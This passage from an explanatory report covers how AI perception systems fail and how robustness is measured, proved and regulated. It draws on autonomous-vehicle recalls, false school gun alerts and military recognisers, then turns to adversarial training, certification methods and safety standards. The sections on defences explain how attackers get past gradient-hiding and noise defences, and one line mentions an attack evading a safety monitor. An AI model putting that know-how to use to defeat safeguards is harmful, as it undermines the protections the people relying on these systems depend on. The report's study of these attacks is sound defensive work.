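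Uber later changed the program so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which case the software had to handle. But keeping the history is useful even if the recogniser still makes mistakes, since a car can avoid a moving object without knowing what it is.

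### Closed freeways

More recent official records often give less detail about where an error began. In June 2026 Waymo decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes two groups of events. On six occasions in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

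Waymo described the Phoenix events as recognition failures. For the Bay Area, it wrote that the system had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cars detected the closure and drove through it anyway. The new software addresses both causes. It also slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, a sensible precaution because it does not depend on confident recognition.

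Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars that run the same software and encounter the same cones are likely to repeat a mistake until somebody intervenes, whereas a human driver who misreads a closure makes that mistake alone. Waymo stopped the repetition by restricting freeway driving and had updated every affected car by 29 June.

In May 2026 Waymo also recalled its robotaxis because some had driven into flooded roads, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The cars may have missed the water, or they may have detected it and misjudged whether they could get through.

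An earlier case was more clearly a failure of prediction. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move. Better object labels alone might not have prevented the collisions, because "pickup truck" was the right label but a poor guide to where the pickup was heading.

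### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone and requires an attentive driver. It includes a separate program meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

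By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

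A person might also miss a car in thick fog, but would know that they could not see and could slow down. This system could carry on at speed without detecting that its cameras were impaired, which is harder to excuse. In July 2026, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to step in. This weakens the argument that the driver is the safeguard, because a driver who can see clearly through the windscreen has no obvious reason to suspect that glare has blinded a camera.

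NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged". It has asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and has demanded background material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, which the company later gave up, but it doesn't show how large that benefit was.

### A crisp packet and a clarinet

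On 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A program made by Omnilert searches the school's camera footage for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The program issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a member of the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

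Police pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner. They found the empty packet in his pocket.

The reviewers had corrected the machine within two minutes, but police came anyway because the correction did not reach the principal. A state inspector general later found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate message cancelling the alert, according to the inspector general's findings, as reported by The Baltimore Banner. Fifteen people had received the notification. The school system sends principals these notices only for information, but a principal who has just seen a possible gun will understandably want to act.

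An Omnilert employee may have seen the picture even earlier. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, writes that the company's staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school. If they did so here, one reviewer let the picture through before three others rejected it.

It is also unclear what the recogniser reacted to. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. The inspector general instead pointed to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an unidentified item sticking out slightly from the fingers. Both explanations may be partly right. Engineers could compare them by running the program on the same scene with a plain packet and then an empty hand.

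Four students sued Omnilert, school officials and the police on 17 November 2026. They allege that the schools introduced the technology without protocols to protect students from false alerts, according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026). In another case in the same county, staff at Parkville High School moved students to a supervised area after an Omnilert alert, and police searched the school but found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*.

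On 9 December 2025, a program from the company ZeroEyes flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida. According to the police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), he was holding it like a shouldered rifle and wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day. Trained ZeroEyes employees check each alert before sending it on, and in this case the reviewer agreed with the program. The alert led to a lockdown, and an officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers looked more closely at the pictures and told him the weapon was probably an instrument.

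"We don't think we made an error," a ZeroEyes founder said in The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), adding that it was better to send police than not. He has a point under the definition of brittleness used here, because the image misled a trained person as well as the machine. Three people rejected the crisp packet alert almost at once, so it is a better example of brittleness.

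The two cases expose different weaknesses in human review. Someone who sees only the flagged still image lacks the surroundings that would reveal a clarinet. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that reviewers who believe seconds are critical will err towards confirming a weapon. Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, also places the weakness in the checking rather than the recognition, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*

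TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off its Wi-AI detector because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the product, so these errors may not be typical of a finished system.

Detectors also miss guns. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had a gun-detection system, but the Post reported that the shooter was too far from the cameras for it to detect the weapon.

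### Why most gun alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if guns are rare. Let p be the share of sightings that really show a gun, h the share of guns that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless sightings that it flags by mistake. The chance that an alert is real is then

chance of a gun, given an alert = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a district's cameras record a million sightings a year of people carrying things, and five of those sightings show a gun. A detector that flags 95 percent of guns and one in a thousand harmless objects would produce about 4.75 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 200 would be real.

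Catching every gun would hardly change that share, because the false alerts come from the 999,995 harmless sightings. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless object in 210,000. Engineers could get closer to that rate by raising the detection threshold, but the detector would then miss more guns.

The sightings and error rates in this example are invented, but the result resembles what happened in Baltimore County. Staff there have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police, the inspector general found. Some of the others may still have shown real guns, such as those carried by police officers visiting a school.

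Rarity also affects how to read a confidence score. The Kenwood alert had a confidence of 90 percent, according to the students' complaint as summarised in Direct Message News' *AI mistook a Doritos bag for a gun* (2026). Suppose the detector's makers had found that answers with this score were right 90 percent of the time on a test set in which half the pictures showed guns. The score would then multiply the odds of a gun by nine, from even odds to nine to one. In a corridor where one sighting in 200,000 shows a gun, the same multiplication would make the probability of a gun about one in 22,000.

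Human review can help a great deal. If reviewers in the example cancel 99 percent of the false alerts and confirm 95 percent of the real ones, about 10 false alerts and 4.5 real ones remain, so nearly a third of the confirmed alerts are real. But the reviewers must judge five or six alerts every school day and will see a real gun only a few times a year. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned in the Post of "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alerts seriously. The calculation is also optimistic, as the clarinet case shows, because it assumes that reviewers' mistakes don't depend on how much an object looks like a gun.

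### Military recognisers away from their training data

Weapon targeting raises the same problem with higher stakes. In 2021, Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's description of an experimental US Air Force target recogniser. It first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy was supposed to be 90 percent, but on the new data it was right only about 25 percent of the time.

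This is a clear case of distribution shift, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the figure can't show which change caused the failure. The figure is also an official's rough estimate, with no published count of test images.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets in images. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Snow makes tanks harder for people to see too, so part of that fall may reflect a harder task rather than a brittle recogniser. Models have improved greatly since this report and the earlier one, and neither gives the accuracy of a system in use today. They do show that a good score under one set of conditions doesn't guarantee a good score under another.

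### Why these cases give no failure rate

A good case report can show that a failure is possible. With recordings like those from Tempe, investigators can also trace the failure through each safeguard and find out which ones should have stopped it. To calculate a failure rate, though, they would need to know how often the system failed and how many chances it had to fail.

The count of failures is incomplete because people mostly report errors that have consequences. If Herzberg had crossed a few seconds earlier, the program might have changed its labels just as often and nobody outside Uber would have heard of it. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds that redactions in federal crash records limit what the public can learn. A report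 that a system was engaged also does not establish that it misrecognised anything.

Successes are just as hard to interpret. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but nobody can work out its accuracy without knowing how many false alerts it raised and how many guns it missed. Missed guns are especially hard to count, because a gun that nobody notices leaves no record.

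The number of chances a system had to fail is often missing. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but the failure rate depends on how many of those trips involved a pedestrian crossing in front of the car away from a crosswalk. One failure would be a rate of 2 percent if there were 50 such trips and 0.02 percent if there were 5,000.

Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million Teslas would be equally misleading, since many of those cars may rarely use FSD or drive in fog. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode. NHTSA could then calculate crashes per mile with FSD on, but it would also need the number of miles driven in fog to calculate a failure rate for fog.

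## Can a recogniser be trained or proved to be robust?

Engineers who cannot calculate a failure rate from past accidents can still try to rule out some failures in advance. They can train a network on pictures altered to fool it, or they can prove that no change to a picture below a certain size will alter the network's answer.

### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training lowers the average penalty on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average penalty after the worst change an attacker could make to each picture. It looks for the weights θ that give the lowest value of

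average over all (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture with the correct label y, f is the network and L is the penalty. As in the definition of an adversarial example, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the perturbation budget.

Suppose a network gives "stop sign" a share of 0.87 for a picture of a stop sign, so the penalty is 0.14. Ordinary training hardly changes the weights. If an attack within the budget can cut the share to 0.12, adversarial training uses the altered picture's penalty of 2.12 and changes the weights much more.

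Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps per picture, so each round of training took about nine times as much computation as usual.

This procedure penalises a network for relying on fragile patterns, and Elimadi's toy networks stopped using them altogether. A network that doesn't use these patterns will probably be less accurate on unaltered pictures.

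### How robust are the best models?

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after a specified attack. The best-known public record is a leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of projected gradient descent. In May 2026 its tables contained these figures, in percent:

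| Test and budget | Model | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Both leading models date from 2023 or 2024. The training works, since ordinary networks get nothing right under the same attack. But changes of at most four brightness levels still make the best ImageNet model on the list misclassify about a quarter of the pictures it had classified correctly.

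These figures vary slightly with the choice of test pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin-L, a robust vision transformer, scored 79.7 percent on unaltered pictures and 62.3 percent under attack. RobustBench gives 78.92 and 59.56 percent for the same model. The paper used a sample of only 1,000 pictures, for which a difference of three points is within the normal sampling error.

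Robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks, mostly of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The robust ImageNet models averaged 46.7 percent accuracy under attack. If we assume ordinary networks get every attacked picture wrong, robust training reduces total errors only when attackers alter more than about 15 percent of all pictures. Few cars will ever be attacked that often. But an attacker can choose the most dangerous moment, so counting errors understates the benefit of robust training.

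Adversarial training can also make a network worse at recognising objects in fog, which a carmaker would need to know. In an example by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network recognised 74.4 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures covered in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks recognised only 22.0 to 38.8 percent. Adversarial training does improve accuracy on this dataset when averaged over many kinds of image damage.

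### Why later attacks break defences

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack can only lower the figure. In RobustBench's tutorial, a model classifies 58 percent of 50 pictures correctly under a simple attack and 52 percent under two stronger ones. For another model, from 2020, the developers reported a robust accuracy of 58 percent, but it scored 53.42 percent under AutoAttack.

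Some defences fail much more badly because they only hide the gradient. Suppose an engineer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. The defence appears to work because projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can still calculate the gradient as if the rounding were not there, and then take steps large enough that the rounding does not erase them. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, much as the designers of the turtle averaged over viewing angles.

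Croce and colleagues therefore restrict their leaderboard to defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no separate optimisation for each picture. They make an exception in principle for defences that come with a proof. Borji's adapted attack evaded the safety monitor, which is another reason to test defences against attackers who know about them.

Adversarial training has lasted better because it changes which patterns the network uses, but it protects only against the kind of change used in training. A network trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel will not necessarily resist a sticker or an infrared lamp, which change a few pixels by much more.

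In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The network was then robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to patterns in new colours.

### Do more data and larger models help?

The same study compared 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Zimmerli and colleagues altered pictures in six ways, including colour shifts, geometric overlays, artificial weather and artistic styles, and measured how often each model misclassified a picture it had got right before the alteration. This failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

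However, most of the larger models had also been trained on more data. When the researchers fitted both factors together, they estimated a gain of only 0.46 points from ten times more data, compared with 12.53 points from a model ten times larger. The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3 percent of the altered pictures. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it.

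People still did better than the models. Six people named pictures under one of the hardest overlays with over 93 percent accuracy at every overlay strength. At the greatest strength, the best of the five models compared misclassified about 13 percent of the pictures that people got right.

None of these alterations used a model's gradient, so the study is weak evidence about attackers who calculate the most harmful change. Scale helps against those attackers when engineers combine it with adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a billion weights on about a billion images. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 71.0 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255, over 11 points above the best model in the RobustBench table, which does not include theirs. To save computation, they did most of the training on small pictures with a one-step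 attack, and used full-size pictures and three-step attacks only at the end.

Scale alone is unlikely to make recognisers fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues used a series of training runs on CIFAR-10 to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent. They estimated that reaching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That estimate extrapolates far beyond their largest run, and better training methods could change it.

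In a small test, people also scored about 90 percent on the attacked pictures, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original label. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of eight brightness levels can matter more in them than in a large photograph. One picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people, but the benchmark would still mark a network correct for labelling it "horse".

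### Pictures made to divide robust models

A network can resist small changes to an image and still draw the line between two classes in a different place than people do. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested this on four robust ImageNet classifiers, including Swin-L. For each picture, they chose two of the classifiers and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input of an image generator until one classifier was confident of the first class and the other was confident of the second.

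They used eight classes and made 168 pictures for each of the six possible pairs of classifiers, or 1,008 in total. All the pictures contained something like an object, though some were hard to describe. Sixty people each saw 168 of them and chose between the two classes without a time limit, so ten people judged each picture.

The four classifiers agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on pictures designed to make them disagree. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so people were not simply guessing. Even when all ten people agreed on a picture, the classifiers matched them only 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time.

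These scores look worse than they are. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, every human answer agrees with exactly one of them, so the pair must average 50 percent. Each classifier was used in the same number of pictures, so all four also had to average 50 percent, although their individual scores could vary. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, and that classifier then scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but not how far they all were from people. Four classifiers that nearly always agreed with people could have produced the same result if the search had found their rare mistakes.

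The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures, so nothing forced their average towards 50 percent. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time, a gap of 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 reached 73.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the models' average was a little over halfway between guessing and human agreement.

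A generator produced the pictures, which were meant to be difficult for models of this kind, so 67.3 percent is not an estimate for street photographs. The study also included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it does not show whether adversarial training had brought these models closer to people, as some earlier experiments suggest it does.

Among the 17 models, the more robust ones did not agree with people more often, though a sample that small could miss a moderate relationship. Hoak, Li and McDaniel examined 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between robustness and similarity to human vision. Reznik and colleagues explain why a model can have one without the other. Adversarial training specifies the answer only for pictures very close to the training pictures, and does not directly specify where one class should end and another begin.

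### A proof based on noise

A proof can replace the endless contest between defences and attacks, at least for changes of a stated kind. Randomised smoothing is the method that works most easily with large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and others proved that this label cannot change as long as the Euclidean size of the attacker's change is below

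radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

This certified radius depends on σ, the standard deviation of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. pA is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and pB is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof works because changing the picture only shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. If 90 percent of the copies then lie on the correct side, the attacker must shift the cloud by 1.28 standard deviations of the noise to tie the vote.

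With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard picture, a change of that size is 0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0017 per value. That is less than half of one brightness step, which is too small for an image file to record. A change of four steps at every value, as in the ImageNet attacks above, has a Euclidean size of about 6.1. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, for a size of √3, or about 1.7. Both changes are far larger than the radius, so the guarantee does not cover them.

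Taking more votes increases the radius only a little. Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so engineers estimate pA from a sample, and the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence. If 100,000 copies all received the same label, they could say with 99.9 percent confidence that pA is at least 0.99993. At σ = 0.5, the radius would still be only about 1.9, and a car could not classify 100,000 copies of every frame. Stronger noise would increase the radius, but it also hides the object, and the picture is already very grainy at σ = 0.5.

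The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. Cohen and others could guarantee the correct label for 49 percent of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and others raised this to 71 percent by removing the noise with an image generator and then using a classifier with several hundred million weights. The share of pictures with a guarantee has risen quickly, but a radius of 0.5 is still tiny for a picture of this size.

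### Checking every case

Exact verification examines the network's arithmetic instead of taking a vote. In many networks, units set negative results to zero. Once we know which units have done so, the rest of the calculation is a plain weighted sum, and a program can find its lowest possible value exactly. This is difficult because a unit may be at zero for some permitted changes to the input and not for others.

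Take a network with one input x, which an attacker can set anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two units:

a = max(0, x − 0.5) and b = max(0, 0.5 − x)

The correct label leads the wrong one by 0.15 − a − b, where a and b are the outputs of two units. Each output can reach 0.1, so a quick estimate puts the lowest possible lead at 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05. A negative lead would mean a wrong answer, so this estimate cannot rule one out. The estimate is too low because a and b cannot both be large at once. If the program splits the problem at x = 0.5, one of the units is zero in each half, so the lead is at least 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. The label therefore stays correct for every permitted input.

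Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce over a billion. Good verifiers avoid most of this splitting by calculating tighter estimates first. In 2017 a verifier called Reluplex handled networks that gave advice on avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 such units. By 2022 the field's annual competition included VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, although some of the test problems for VGG-16 allowed only a few pixel values to change.

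A network's size is also a poor measure of what a verifier has proved about it. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the best methods of the early 2020s could prove the correct label for only about 40 percent of the test pictures. The most robust network still classified 73.71 percent correctly under attack. For any one network, the true robust accuracy lies between the share a verifier can prove and the share that survives the best known attack. Engineers usually have to train a network specially to make that gap small, which tends to lower its accuracy further.

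### Proofs against stickers

An attacker can change the pixels in a patch by any amount, so neither a small radius nor a budget of 8/255 covers patches. Proofs against patches instead assume a limit on the area that the attacker controls. PatchCleanser, a method that Chong Xiang and others published in 2022, covers parts of the picture with blank masks, arranged so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is.

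In the first round, the program classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, for each answer that differs from the majority, it keeps the mask that produced that answer and adds a second mask in each position in turn. It accepts a minority answer only if the second mask never changes it. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

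The guarantee depends on checking in advance that the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does, and an attacker then adds a patch, the view whose mask hides the patch contains nothing from the attacker, so its label is correct under any second mask. A wrong label from another view changes when the second mask covers the patch, and so fails the test. The program therefore returns the correct label whatever the patch looks like.

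PatchCleanser could guarantee the correct label for 62.1 percent of ImageNet test pictures against a single square patch covering 2 percent of the picture. It classified 83.9 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, so this protection reduced accuracy far less than most adversarial training does. Later methods have probably improved on these figures.

A square with 2 percent of the area of a standard picture is about 32 pixels wide, so the stop sign that was 25 pixels wide at 50 metres would fit inside it. A mask large enough to hide such a patch could also hide the whole sign, leaving the classifier nothing to recognise. The guarantee also covers only one patch, whereas the stickers that made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign were several separate rectangles. Engineers can extend the masks to several patches, but then the classifier has to recognise the object from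 even less of the picture.

### A stable label can be wrong

All these proofs concern whether a label changes, not whether it is correct. A useless program that answers "stop sign" to every picture has an unlimited certified radius, since no change to a picture can alter its answer. In tests, researchers avoid this problem by counting only the pictures that the program labels correctly, which they can identify because people have already labelled the test pictures. On the road, nobody has labelled the next frame, so a car can calculate that its answer is stable but has no human label to check it against.

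Such a calculation can still show that an attacker has not altered the car's answer. It does so when the radius around the picture that the car receives is larger than any change the attacker could have made. But the answer may be wrong for other reasons. In Tempe nobody had altered anything, and a guarantee that the label "other" was stable would not have shown that the object was a pedestrian.

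If the permitted changes include some that turn one object into another, as in the pictures that no longer looked like horses, a network guaranteed to keep its label must be wrong about some of the images. A larger radius is therefore not always better, and no formula based on pixel values can identify the point at which a person would start to see something else.

The radius also does not correspond to a physical distance in the street. Suppose a sign 25 pixels tall moves one pixel sideways in the frame. Along just one of its edges, 25 pixels with three values each may change by half the brightness range, a Euclidean change of √75 × 0.5, or about 4.3. This harmless movement is nearly seven times the radius of 0.64. To prove that a recogniser can handle it, engineers would have to describe the movement mathematically and verify the network over the whole range of movement. They can do this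 for simple shifts and rotations, but nobody has a complete formula for all the ways a stop sign can appear on camera and still be recognisable to a driver.

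## What must be shown before a human-facing system is approved?

A company that calls its driving system "certified" may have a mathematical proof, a favourable assessment against a technical standard, a government's permission to sell, or only its own signed declaration.

A mathematical certificate, such as one from randomised smoothing, guarantees only that small changes to one picture cannot alter its label. Conformity with a standard means the company did the work the standard describes, such as listing hazards and testing for them. Companies can often choose whether to have an outside assessor check this work. With type approval, a public authority examines a vehicle's design before anyone may sell it. EU countries use this system, while American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for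 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA can still investigate and order a recall afterwards.

In the United States, a manufacturer's self-certification is weak evidence that its car recognises objects reliably. According to Sidley, as of March 2026 there was no federal regulation on automated driving systems for a car to meet. The nearest equivalent is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which includes track tests with dummy pedestrians in daylight and darkness. A car can pass a fixed set of such tests and still fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

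### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Car regulators call it a safety case. The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one.

For a robotaxi, the broad claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk on one city's streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour when there is no snow. These conditions are its operational design domain. A narrower claim is that the car stops at stop signs, and a still narrower one is that its detector finds each sign from at least 32 metres away, in time for gentle braking. The evidence for this last claim could be a test on 3,000 different signs. The case also needs an argument that those signs resemble the city's, and a list of assumptions, such as that the camera lens is clean. Another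 claim must then cover what the car does when the lens is dirty.

This structure lets an assessor look for the weakest step, perhaps by asking how many of the 3,000 signs had stickers. A safety case for Uber's test car would have had to include the claim that the operator watched the road, which somebody could have checked against recordings of operators at work. But the company writes its own case, and a well-organised argument can still omit a hazard that nobody thought of.

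### Which rules cover recognition, and which set a number?

These are the main documents as they stood in early December 2026:

| Document | Date | Evidence about recognition | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition 2018 | Only indirectly | Rates for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Yes, including the limits of sensors | The maker sets targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Yes, including training data | None |
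| UL 4600 | First edition 2020 | Yes, within a safety case | None |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Expected in force January 2027 | Yes, within a safety case | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, including attacks | The maker declares accuracy |
| EU and US guidance for large aircraft | In use | Not specific to machine learning | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |

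ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a chip that breaks or a program that departs from its specification. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily somebody can keep control. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. On the scale reproduced in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), a potentially fatal failure in a common situation gets level B if the driver can easily control it and level D if that is difficult or impossible. Removing the driver can therefore make the requirements stricter even if the recogniser stays the same.

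This approach suits recognisers badly because it requires a written specification to check the program against. As the National Academies point out, the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. In Tempe, Uber's program was following its design when it kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg.

ISO 21448 covers cases in which everything works as designed but the design or the sensors are inadequate. Under this standard, engineers look for conditions, such as glare, that trigger dangerous behaviour, and estimate how much risk remains from conditions they have not yet found. A separate cybersecurity standard covers deliberate attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI components, from choosing training data to monitoring the components in use. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a document from a UN group on AI in vehicles that lists 23 risks,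 including distribution shift and insufficient test coverage, and matches them with ISO/PAS 8800 and other texts. The document gives engineers a checklist but does not set a score that a recogniser must reach.

Under UL 4600, an American standard, the maker of an autonomous product writes a safety case, and an independent assessor reviews it. The case must cover perception and machine learning, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy.

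The best-known number comes from aviation, where European and American guidance sets a limit of about one failure that could destroy a large aircraft in a billion flight hours. The figure applies to a failure's effect on the aircraft, and engineers do not prove by testing that software meets it. Lohn quotes a warning in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they would for random hardware failures. Programmers instead follow a strict process in which they trace their code to written requirements, which they cannot do with millions of learned weights.

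The European aviation agency, EASA, has therefore drafted a substitute called learning assurance. Its March 2024 guidance covers the quality of the data, how well performance should carry over to new data, and whether small changes to the input disrupt the model's output. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications. The American agency, the FAA, published a roadmap for developing such methods in July 2024, but it does not set requirements.

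### The UN rules and the EU AI Act

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two texts are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and global technical regulation No. 26, for a wider group that includes the United States.

No. 185 is still formally a draft, although headlines announced that the UN had adopted the rules. According to a United Nations notice of 30 July (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation depends on national action. Each participating country should begin the process of incorporating it or explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal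 for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

Under the draft global regulation on automated driving systems, a manufacturer must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, submit a safety case, and keep monitoring the cars after sale. It must test them in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The system must detect and respond to objects that matter for driving. It must also pose no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

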